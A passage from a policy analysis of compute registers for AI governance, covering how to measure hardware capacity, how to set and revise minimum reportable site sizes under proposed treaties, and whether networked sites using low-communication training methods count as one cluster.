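| 16-bit numbers | 990 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The figure 1,979 appears twice, so an operator who quotes it must also tell the regulator which number format it refers to and whether it includes sparsity. A rule that set a minimum of 10^18 operations per second without specifying either could apply from about 1,010 H100s or from 253, depending on the reading. If the rule specified only one, the number of chips could still differ by a factor of two. The Commerce proposal in the Federal Register, for example, excludes sparsity but names no format.

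Newer chips widen the range because they also handle 4-bit numbers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a 1 GW facility with 8,000 racks of 120 kW each at about 10^22 operations per second. At 1 to 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, one would expect a tenth of that. The number format probably accounts for the difference. If each rack is a GB200 NVL72, Rahman's 16-bit figures without sparsity give 1.3 × 10^21 for the whole facility. Switching to 4-bit numbers multiplies this by four and sparsity multiplies it by two, giving 1.0 × 10^22. An operator could honestly report either figure as the site's speed.

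The choice of number format also affects how a site minimum relates to a model threshold. Scher and colleagues rate hardware by its 16-bit speed, but they count a training run in 16-bit equivalents or in operations actually performed, whichever is higher. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit numbers and one year in 8-bit numbers. A drafter who divides the model threshold by a site's registered speed will therefore overestimate the time needed to violate it.

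A site's peak rating is the same whether its machines are busy or idle. No site runs at its peak for long, but this shouldn't rule out the measure, because the operator of an idle site could put it to work the next day.

### Total processing performance

Export officials also had to deal with chips that have several speeds. Their solution, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is to multiply the speed by the length of the numbers:

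TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. An H100 does about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it does about 990 trillion, and 2 × 990 × 8 is also 15,840. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so TPP hardly changes. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,440.

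The data sheet's figure of 990 trillion operations already includes multiplications and additions as separate operations, so doubling it would be a mistake. Rounding can also matter near the limit. Scher and colleagues set their limit at exactly 16 H100s and rate each at 989 rather than 990, which gives 253,184. An operator who used 990 would conclude that 16 H100s exceed the limit. A regulator can prevent such disputes by publishing an official value for each chip. The list should give the exact version, as Scher and colleagues do when they specify the H100 SXM, because Nvidia also sells slower cards under the H100 name.

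If a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves, its TPP gives no more information than its 16-bit speed. TPP is more useful for unusual chips. A processor that handled only 8-bit numbers, at 2,000 trillion operations per second, would count as zero under a rule based on 16-bit speed, but its TPP would be 16,000 (2,000 × 8), slightly more than an H100's.

Exporters already hold much of the data. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally falls under the strictest US controls if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, is just above that threshold at 4,992. The threshold applies to single chips, whereas a register would add the values for a whole site. Export licence applicants must submit the total aggregated TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, but the buyer may later divide one shipment among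 several sites.

Chips with equal TPP are not always equally useful. Fifty A100s have nearly the same TPP as 16 H100s, but A100s lack the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that lets H100s double their speed. A developer who can train in that format would get about twice as much work from the H100s.

### Why memory can matter separately from speed

A chip can run a model at full speed only if the model fits in the memory attached to it, or to other chips working with it. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so holding it takes at least two H100s with 80 GB each. Training needs several times more memory than running the finished model, because the chips must also store corrections to each parameter.

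Memory and speed do not rise together from one generation of chips to the next. The comparison below uses the chip ratings in Rahman's hardware tables. A regulator should check these ratings against the manufacturers' data sheets before writing them into a rule.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200, in a GB200 NVL72 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
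| TPP | 4,992 | 15,840 | 36,000 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory per H100-equivalent of speed | 254 GB | 80 GB | 84 GB |
| Most chips within 16 H100-equivalents | 50 | 16 | 7 |
| Most chips within 1,280 GB | 16 | 16 | 6 |

The A100 has as much memory as the H100 but less than a third of the speed. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore allow 50 A100s, whose combined 4,000 GB of memory could hold a model about three times as large as 16 H100s could. For this reason Rahman recommends that regulators limit memory as well as speed.

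Memory would be a bad measure on its own. Google's TPU v6e is nearly as fast as an H100 but has only 32 GB, so 40 of them would stay within a 1,280 GB limit while providing about 37 H100-equivalents. Sixteen unconnected workstations with 1,280 GB in total also cannot hold one large model the way two well-connected servers with the same total can. Operators can also keep part of a model in a server's ordinary memory, which is much slower but does not count towards a limit on accelerator memory. Scher and colleagues treat speed as the main measure because they think a chip's other properties matter less, and that seems right for most registers.

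### Megawatts at a mixed site

Suppose a data centre draws 20 MW, and AI hardware with its share of the cooling accounts for 5% of that, or 1 MW. If each H100-equivalent uses 1 to 1.2 kW, the site has 830 to 1,000 of them. An official who knew only the total and assumed it all went to AI would estimate 16,700 to 20,000. A 2 MW site full of AI chips would have twice the AI capacity of the 20 MW site, but a 10 MW minimum would cover only the 20 MW site.

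Asking for the percentage of AI hardware is useful only if the rule specifies what it is a percentage of, because AI racks use far more power than ordinary ones. If one rack in twenty is an AI rack drawing 120 kW, and the others draw 10 kW each, the AI racks use 39% of the power. A 20 MW site with this mix would have about 6,500 to 7,700 H100-equivalents, but could report "5% AI hardware" if it counted racks.

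Universities often run mixed sites. *Hyperion* (2026) describes a university cluster with 291 ordinary servers, 44 with GPUs and 8 with extra memory. During one upgrade, its operators retired older servers and used the freed power for newer, more efficient ones, so AI capacity could rise without any increase in the electricity supply. The upgrade included 36 A100s and four H100s, which come to about 15 H100-equivalents. The university had also bought 88 older V100s in 2019. Metering the cluster's electricity can't show whether it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, because that depends on whether the rule counts the V100s as AI chips.

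Even the number of megawatts depends on which figure an operator reports. Rated capacity is the load that the site's equipment can support, contracted capacity is what the utility has agreed to supply, and measured use is what the meters record. According to The Vanguard USA, Johari gave the example of a data centre that books 100 MW and uses 50 MW. One site might have a rated capacity of 20 MW, a contract for 30 MW because its owner plans another hall, and an average use of 12 MW. If the reporting threshold were 15 MW, the site would have to report based on its rated or contracted capacity, but not based on its measured use.

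Rated and contracted capacity both include space that may be empty, while average power use falls when chips sit idle. If a drafter has to use power, the highest hourly IT load of the year is probably the best compromise, but it gives only an upper limit on AI hardware. At 700 watts per chip, a site with 20 MW can run at most about 28,600 H100s at full power, and it may have none. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power consumption alone.

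Scher and colleagues would ask governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated hardware, which would make power a better guide to AI capacity. They concede that separating the equipment may not be worth the effort.

### A test with two limits

A drafter can make a site reportable if it exceeds either of two limits, as the amended treaty draft does with speed and memory. Fifty A100s stay within the speed limit but exceed the memory limit. A group of 32 TPU v6e chips, which the treaty draft gives as an example of a covered cluster, exceeds the speed limit at about 30 H100-equivalents but stays within the memory limit at 1,024 GB. A rule that required a site to exceed both limits would exempt both groups.

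The operator can easily work out both totals from the same inventory, but proving that the specifications are correct is harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau only for chips below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory. Exporters have to supply five specifications, including memory capacity and peak power, and an independent laboratory must test samples before shipment. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work on the forms, excluding the laboratory's time. A compute register could reuse the specifications without testing chips again at every site.

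The larger drawback is that more small sites have to report. The Austrian humanities cluster has twelve H200s and eight smaller cards at its main site in Graz. The H200s alone put it over the memory limit, as H200s did for the company with a thousand sites. A laboratory with 17 A100s would also have to register, although it has barely 5 H100-equivalents. In a treaty, the extra reporting is probably worthwhile, because a violator would choose whichever hardware the rule overlooked. For an industrial survey, a single limit on speed should be enough, since these sites would add little to the total.

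Whether there is one limit or two, operators should declare the model and number of their chips and leave the conversion to the regulator. The register in the treaty draft would also list serial numbers and the connections between chips, and would be updated at least every 90 days. With such records, a regulator can switch from 16-bit speed to TPP, or add a memory limit, without asking registered sites for new figures, though it would still have to find the sites that only the new limit covers.

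## Setting and revising the minimum size of a reportable site

Proposed minimums for a reportable site so far range from 16 to about 101,000 H100-equivalents. A drafter can base the minimum on the hardware that could train the AI model the rule is meant to catch, which often gives a low number. Counting the sites that would then have to report tends to push the minimum up again.

### From a model threshold to a number of chips

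The calculation needs only one formula:

training computation = peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100-equivalents do about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second and would take 5.0 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

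To find a site minimum, the drafter divides the model threshold by utilisation and time. If an undeclared site should need at least a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, the minimum is 10^24 / (0.4 × 31.6 million seconds), or 7.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which equals about 80 H100-equivalents. If six months is long enough, the minimum is 160 H100-equivalents. For a model threshold of 10^26 FLOP, both minimums are a hundred times as high.

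The length of time is a policy choice, and drafters have made very different ones, mostly without saying so. Koopmanschap and Barten list the model thresholds that accompany the hardware limits in several proposals. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speeds, a site exactly at each limit would take this long:

| Proposal | Hardware limit | Model threshold | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, reporting | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
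| *Keep the Future Human*, licensing | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 years |
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| MIRI draft, prohibited post-training | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| MIRI draft, prohibited training | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 years |

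Under the Commerce proposal, a company with a cluster just below the hardware threshold could have trained a reportable model in a month. It would still have had to report the model, so the hardware threshold was only a backup. A treaty has to rely more on the hardware threshold, because a violator will not report the model.

The fifth row shows a weak point in the MIRI draft, which prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model) on models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain their 16-chip limit using the other two thresholds. Under their assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic", an unregistered site could break the post-training ban in 73 days. To extend that to two years, the limit would have to be 1.6 H100-equivalents, which nobody has proposed.

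### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each site as if it operated alone. Ten equal sites that shared a training run without loss of efficiency would finish in a tenth of the time one site would need. How close real sites can come to this depends mainly on the links between them.

This time estimate is also sensitive to the assumed number format and utilisation. For 16 H100s, it falls from 5.0 years to two under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. A cautious drafter should assume the fastest combination of format and utilisation that a competent developer could manage, because a violator would use it.

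A limit that forces very long training times also adds less safety than it seems to. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Someone facing a two-year run could therefore wait a year for better methods and do the equivalent training in eight months, finishing four months earlier. Nobody would start a 7.9-year run under these conditions, so a limit that imposes 7.9 years is hardly safer than one that imposes five. This changes if research restrictions stop methods from improving, as the treaty's drafters intend, because a patient violator would then gain nothing by waiting. MIRI notes, though, that a run of 730 days would be unprecedented and might be detected.

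Finally, the formula assumes that the model threshold is set correctly. If a dangerous model needed only 10^20 FLOP, a single H100 could train it in 28 hours at full speed, and no site minimum would help.

### How many sites there are

The worldwide site counts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and are now mainly of historical interest. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval), but warned that this range was probably too low because company-owned and Chinese data centres were missing. They gave no separate estimate for 1 MW, roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. That number must have been between 1,325 and 30,000, the top of the range for 0.1 MW, which is too wide a span to plan a register around.

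Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) give a newer count in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records and identified those they considered AI-oriented. If published plans go ahead, there will be 391 AI-oriented sites by 2030, making up 4% of the sites but 29% of the power capacity, at 48.5 GW. The four largest campuses account for 10.1 GW, about a fifth of the AI total. The average AI-oriented site would have 124 MW, ten times the average of the others.

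These findings aren't enough to justify setting the minimum at 10 MW and asking only a few hundred operators to report, because Xie and colleagues identified AI sites partly by their size. Where a site had no published evidence of AI hardware, their model classified it using features such as power capacity, rack density and cooling, so a small site was less likely to be classified as AI-oriented. They treat sites without evidence as unresolved and don't claim that those sites have no AI chips. A university cluster or a rented row of racks in an ordinary data centre would probably be among the unresolved sites.

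According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, but the remaining 17 million chips are too many to all be in small ones, so many of them must be in large sites that it had not catalogued. Nobody seems to have published a distribution of AI chips by size of site. Without one, a drafter can't tell whether a 10 MW minimum would cover 90% of the chips or half of them.

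There is reason to expect a substantial amount of AI compute at medium-sized sites. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), which simulates the electricity use of whole facilities, puts typical colocation data centres, where several customers rent space, at 500 kW to 20 MW. It notes that operators often place inference sites, which run finished models for users, in cities to shorten response times, and that the power available there keeps these sites smaller. It simulates a 1 MW example. A 10 MW minimum would exclude such a site from a register meant to cover both the training and the use of AI.

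### Drawing a coverage curve

A coverage curve shows how much capacity a register would capture for a given number of reporting sites. To draw it, the regulator ranks all known sites from largest to smallest, then plots the running count of sites on the horizontal axis and their combined share of total capacity on the vertical axis. Each point corresponds to a possible minimum, which is the size of the last site added. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because each further site is smaller than the one before.

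A hypothetical country has a million H100-equivalents. Four sites have 100,000 each, 30 have 10,000, 150 have 1,000, 1,000 have 100 and 1,900 have 20. The remaining 12,000 belong to the company with 12 at each of a thousand sites.

| Minimum, H100-equivalents | Sites that report | Capacity covered | Capacity left out, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 40% | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 70% | 300,000 |
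| 1,000 | 184 | 85% | 150,000 |
| 100 | 1,184 | 95% | 50,000 |
| 16 | 3,084 | 98.8% | 12,000 |
| 12 | 4,084 | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the minimum from 10,000 to 1,000 adds 150 sites and 15% of the country's capacity, while lowering it from 100 to 16 adds 1,900 sites and 3.8% of capacity. For an industrial survey, 1,000 seems a sensible minimum. A treaty inspector would be more concerned with the capacity left out, shown in the last column. At a minimum of 1,000, that is 150,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in under five hours if they worked together perfectly, or in under three weeks at a hundredth of that efficiency.

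The regulator has to take the total from a source other than the list of sites, such as chip sales. If it divides by the capacity of the sites it already knows, the curve will reach 100% however many sites are missing. A curve drawn from Xie and colleagues' 391 sites would have this fault. Suppose sales records in the invented country show a million H100-equivalents but the site list accounts for only 850,000. The curve should stop at 85%, and the regulator should draw two versions of the rest, one that puts the missing 150,000 in a few large sites and one that spreads them over many small ones. If both versions give the same minimum, the gap doesn't matter much. Otherwise, it would be better to trace more chips before setting the minimum.

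Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres, partly because many existing data centres have enough power for a worrying cluster of about 5,000 chips. A regulator that keeps a site register could still use sales records to write to the buyers of small numbers of chips, instead of searching millions of buildings.

A curve is also accurate only if every site above the minimum reports, which has not happened in Europe. In the first round of reporting under the EU's 500 kW rule, about 770 data centres took part, or roughly 36% of the 2,000 or more thought to be eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The number eligible is uncertain. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) lists, among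 its sources for baseline figures, a commercial database to which operators mostly submit their own entries. Reporting has not improved much since the first round, and the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised the second. If only a third of sites report, lowering the minimum will add less to the register than getting the sites already covered to comply.

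### What it costs to report

The Commerce Department expected reporting to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, which implies about 330 hours per company. At that rate, reports for the 3,084 sites above 16 H100-equivalents in the invented country would take about a million hours a year. But the Department's estimate allowed for detailed questions about AI models, and a form limited to an address, a chip model and a quantity should take far less time. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed about 17 minutes of paperwork per application in its 2026 rule on chip exports. If a site return took as long and were due every quarter, returns for all 3,084 sites would take about 3,500 hours a year, less than the Department's total for at most 15 companies.

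A low minimum is workable if small sites only have to fill in a short form. A drafter could require that form from every site above 16 H100-equivalents and reserve the detailed questions for sites above 10,000.

By keeping its threshold high, the Department also avoided having to analyse the rule's effect on small businesses. US agencies must normally do this for a new rule unless they certify that it will not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses. The proposal in the Federal Register includes that certification, on the grounds that everyone affected was a "well-resourced" technology company. An agency that wanted reports from every owner of 17 H100s could not use the same argument.

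The cost of inspections is harder to reduce. Scher and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. That is a quarter of the number of sites that the 16-chip minimum would catch in the invented country alone. They propose reducing the number of sites. Under their treaty, states may not house AI chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the treaty's technical body can require states to move chips into fewer facilities. Owners of small clusters would then use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. This lets a treaty keep a low minimum without requiring inspections of thousands of sites, but an ordinary national register would not give regulators the authority to make a university give up its server room.

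### Sixteen or sixty-four

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 chips. It allows small experiments, but a prohibited training run would take two years, which makes it impractical. They think training on this scale probably poses little risk if the treaty also restricts research on better methods. Very few individuals own that many chips. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They still say the limit might have to come down to 8.

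The point about individuals needs a qualification, because a collection of gaming hardware might also be reportable. Mauricio Baker and colleagues calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so an internet café with 50 such cards would have 16.5 H100-equivalents. The café might have to register, since the treaty draft can also cover repurposed hardware. Baker and colleagues conclude that checking the use of tens of AI chips would in practice mean checking that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards.

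One objection to the limit is that it is much stricter than necessary, and that a limit of 64 H100s would be enough. The largest training runs to date used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe, so the objector would accept an unmonitored cluster that took about 50 years to match one. With 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 16 chips would take about 200 years, and 64 would take about 50. Memory makes the task harder still, because a model of that size would not fit on so few chips.

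MIRI's side replies that the two calculations concern different models. The treaty prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs. On the drafters' assumptions, 64 H100s could reach that limit in six months. The objection also uses 16-bit speeds, although developers can now train with 8-bit numbers, and correcting this alone reduces the number of H100s needed from 64 to 32.

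The allowance for better algorithms is another weakness. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they improve tenfold in about two years, so a 50-year margin depends on research restrictions working almost perfectly for decades. The treaty also depends on those restrictions, but it leaves more room for them to fail.

Within the treaty's own terms, 64 is too high. Anyone who prefers it really disagrees with the 10^24 FLOP threshold. MIRI acknowledges that it set this threshold well below models it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. Its reason is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later. If algorithms improved threefold a year until then, 10^24 FLOP would produce what had previously taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, falls within that range, so the limit would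 be less severe than it looks.

A limit of 64 would require fewer sites to report than a limit of 16. In the invented country, it would exempt the 1,900 sites with 20 H100-equivalents each and lose coverage of only 3.8% of capacity. But it would also make structuring easier, because an operator hiding 12,000 H100-equivalents would need 188 sites instead of 750. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and there is little reason to think that a cluster of 64 would be much easier to find. The lower limit is therefore worth having mainly because it forces a violator to use more sites and places a legal duty on everyone else.

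### Compute as a first filter

All these calculations assume that computation is related to danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, disputes this in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It argues that a model trained with a lot of computation may pose little threat, and that a better-designed one trained with less may be far more dangerous. It wants the government to set thresholds for performance and change them as models improve.

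MIRI agrees that limiting capabilities directly would be better, but argues that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can estimate the computation before training begins, and an inspector can check the estimate against the chips. MIRI also concedes that better data and algorithms can make a model more capable with less computation, that the effects of computation used after the main training run are poorly understood, and that there is no settled way to count total computation.

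*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article, describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that may be high-risk and "trigger further scrutiny". On this view, crossing a threshold gives officials a reason to look more closely at a model but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

A performance threshold could replace a model threshold but not a site minimum, because an official can test a finished model but can't test a room of chips in the same way until somebody runs a model on it. The Center's objection therefore applies more to how a regulator uses the register than to the register itself. An operator's entry shouldn't by itself lead to restrictions on its models.

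Using the register as a first filter favours a low minimum with light duties over a high minimum with heavy duties, provided that the reporting form is short. Officials can correct a false alarm by asking another question, but they won't know to ask about a site that the register missed.

### Why the right minimum changes

Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents so that a prohibited run would take two years. If the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run started one year later would take eight months on the same hardware, and a run started two years later would take less than three months.

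| Years after the limit is set | Computation needed to match a 10^24 FLOP model | Time on 16 H100-equivalents | Limit that would keep the time at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 24 months | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days | 0.6 |

After three years the limit would have to be below one H100. No register could keep lowering its limit that quickly for long as algorithms improve, which is why the treaty draft restricts research as well as hardware. MIRI says more recent data suggest the decline is even faster than threefold.

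Faster chips bring ordinary equipment above a fixed limit. A laboratory could own two eight-chip H100 servers and remain exempt under the treaty draft, at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. The B200 chip came two years later. At its ratings in the GB200 system, eight chips have 18.2 H100-equivalents of speed and 1,536 GB of memory, so they exceed both of the draft's limits.

One eight-chip B200 server exceeds 16 H100-equivalents if its chips perform about as well as those in the GB200. The chips would have to be 12% slower than the GB200's to stay within the speed limit, and have no more than 160 GB of memory each to stay within the memory limit. A laboratory that replaced its two old servers with one of these would have to register it, even though it would have fewer chips than before.

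Better algorithms are a reason to lower the minimum if the purpose is to prevent a certain capability, while faster chips are a reason to raise it if the purpose is to keep the number of reporting sites manageable. The Commerce Department expected its rule to cover more companies over time, and noted in the Federal Register that later changes to the technical conditions might limit this growth. Scher and colleagues, who want to stop a capability from emerging, discuss only lowering their minimum.

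Newer chips do more computing on the same power, so a reporting limit that stays fixed in megawatts exempts sites with more and more computing capacity over time. A limit fixed in FLOP/s has the opposite effect, because it gradually extends to more modest equipment.

### Fixed limits, reviews and indexes

Operators can plan around a fixed limit. The EU set its 500 kW minimum in 2023, and the law firm Linklaters reports that a draft 2026 regulation on labelling data centres keeps the same figure. This is reasonable for an energy register, because a kilowatt measures the same amount of power from year to year. In a compute register, a fixed limit would leave the drift in one direction or the other uncorrected until legislators revised the limit.

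The alternative is to let officials change the number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The Commerce proposal would have had the Secretary revise the technical conditions as appropriate, but it set no timetable and no test for when a change was due. An agency with other priorities can easily leave such a power unused.

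Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the minimum size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft doesn't specify how soon newly covered sites would have to register. If they could wait for the next regular update, which may be up to 90 days away, the emergency change might expire before any of them declared its chips. A shorter registration deadline for emergency changes would solve this.

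Under automatic indexing, a formula in the rule changes the minimum each year without a vote. This works well only if officials can measure the index and nobody can easily dispute it. Chip speed qualifies, because manufacturers publish ratings. Speed rose by a factor of about 2.3 in the two years between the H100 and the B200, or about 1.5 a year. A minimum of 16 H100-equivalents indexed to that rate would rise to 24 after one year and 54 after three. An industrial survey could use such an index to keep roughly the same kinds of firms on its list.

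The same index would make things worse in a treaty. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, then after three years 54 H100-equivalents could take eight days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. An index based on algorithmic progress would move the minimum in the right direction, but estimates of that progress are too uncertain to write into a formula. If the formula assumed a threefold annual improvement and the true rate were fourfold, the minimum would be more than twice as high as it should be after three years.

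A survey could also tie its minimum to coverage, for example by setting it each year at the size needed to include 90% of the chips sold in the country. The regulator would recalculate the minimum from the latest sales records and publish it some months before it took effect. A treaty would do better with a scheduled review at least once a year and the emergency power to lower the limit between reviews. The reviewers should have to publish how long an unregistered site would need to reach each model threshold, along with their assumptions about utilisation and number format, so that leaving the limit at 16 would at least be a deliberate decision.

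Each time the minimum falls, the regulator has to find sites it has no records of. The draft EU regulation described by Linklaters would let data centres below 500 kW report voluntarily, as well as those still being designed or built. These reports would give officials some idea of the sites just below the minimum. Only operators willing to be counted would report, so the regulator should compare the reports with chip sales before using them to extend the coverage curve.

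## Judging whether networked sites work as one cluster

If two sites can share a training run, a regulator may need to add their chips together before applying any limit. Whether they can share one depends on how much data has to move between them. Some recent runs have cut that amount by a factor of thousands, so a link that was once far too slow for training may now be fast enough.

### Why training normally needs fast links

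Training changes a model's parameters in a long series of small steps. A developer with many machines usually gives each one a copy of the model and a different share of the data. At every step, each machine works out how its data would change each parameter. The machines then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the same average. This keeps the copies identical, but no machine can start the next step until the average is ready.

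A gradient contains one number for every parameter. At 16 bits per number, the gradient for a model with 72 billion parameters is 1,152 gigabits, which must be sent at each step. This would take about four seconds over a 300 Gbit/s link and 19 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s link. Over 110,000 steps, sending the gradients alone would take four years on the slower link.

If a model does not fit on one machine, the developer also has to split the model itself, for example by putting the first few layers on one machine and the next few on another. These machines pass intermediate results back and forth throughout each training step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on training over the internet by the company Pluralis Research, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers.

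One slow or broken machine also holds up all the others. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Companies therefore have good reasons to make their machines less dependent on each other, even inside one building.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method from 2023 in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper by a team at Google, sets out the calculation. All M sites start from the same parameters, θ. After H steps, site number m has the parameters θ_m, and the sites work out

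average change = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

A second optimiser then applies this change to θ with momentum, meaning it also carries over part of the earlier changes. This gives better models than averaging the copies alone. Every site starts again from the updated θ.

With H at 500, the sites exchange data once every 500 training steps instead of after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that model quality fell only slightly at that setting. Each exchange is as large as before, but a variant called Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in pieces at different times while training continues. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

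Training across several sites is less efficient in two ways. Sites may still lose time waiting for data, and the model learns less from the same amount of computation because the sites' copies of it drift apart between exchanges. Developers often publish only the share of time their chips were busy, which doesn't measure the second loss. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of one site, but this extrapolates far beyond the eight sites measured.

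The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites work without waiting for each other. A central program updates the model as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent results, and a site that breaks down catches up later. In the Google team's simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a system split into sixteen independent groups spent 86% of the available time on useful work, against 40% for a single tightly coupled system. The team's physical tests used thousands of chips.

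### What volunteers and start-ups have trained

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when many people contribute hardware with no central coordinator. More is publicly known about decentralised training, although no project had worked entirely without a coordinator when they wrote.

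*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest decentralised training run so far. The figure for its computation in the comparison below uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of the 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Computation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines with 112 H100s in all | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Chips busy 82% of the time |
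| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 17 at a time on average; at least 70 overall | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, 330 overall, plus the company's own | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% as much text processed, per unit of rated speed, as on an H100 cluster |

INTELLECT-1 was a weak model for its size. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained centrally on twice as much data, scored 41.7%. Covenant-72B did much better, with 67.1% against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, although it scored lower on some other tests. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing data. Better data could easily make up for a loss from training over the internet, so the result shows that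 volunteers can train a competent model of this size, but not how much efficiency they gave up.

Pluralis-8B is more informative on that point because the company compared it with a centralised run and got close results. It was also trained on weaker hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards. Each contributor held only some of the model's layers, so a legal definition that refers to sites "training copies of the same model" would exclude them.

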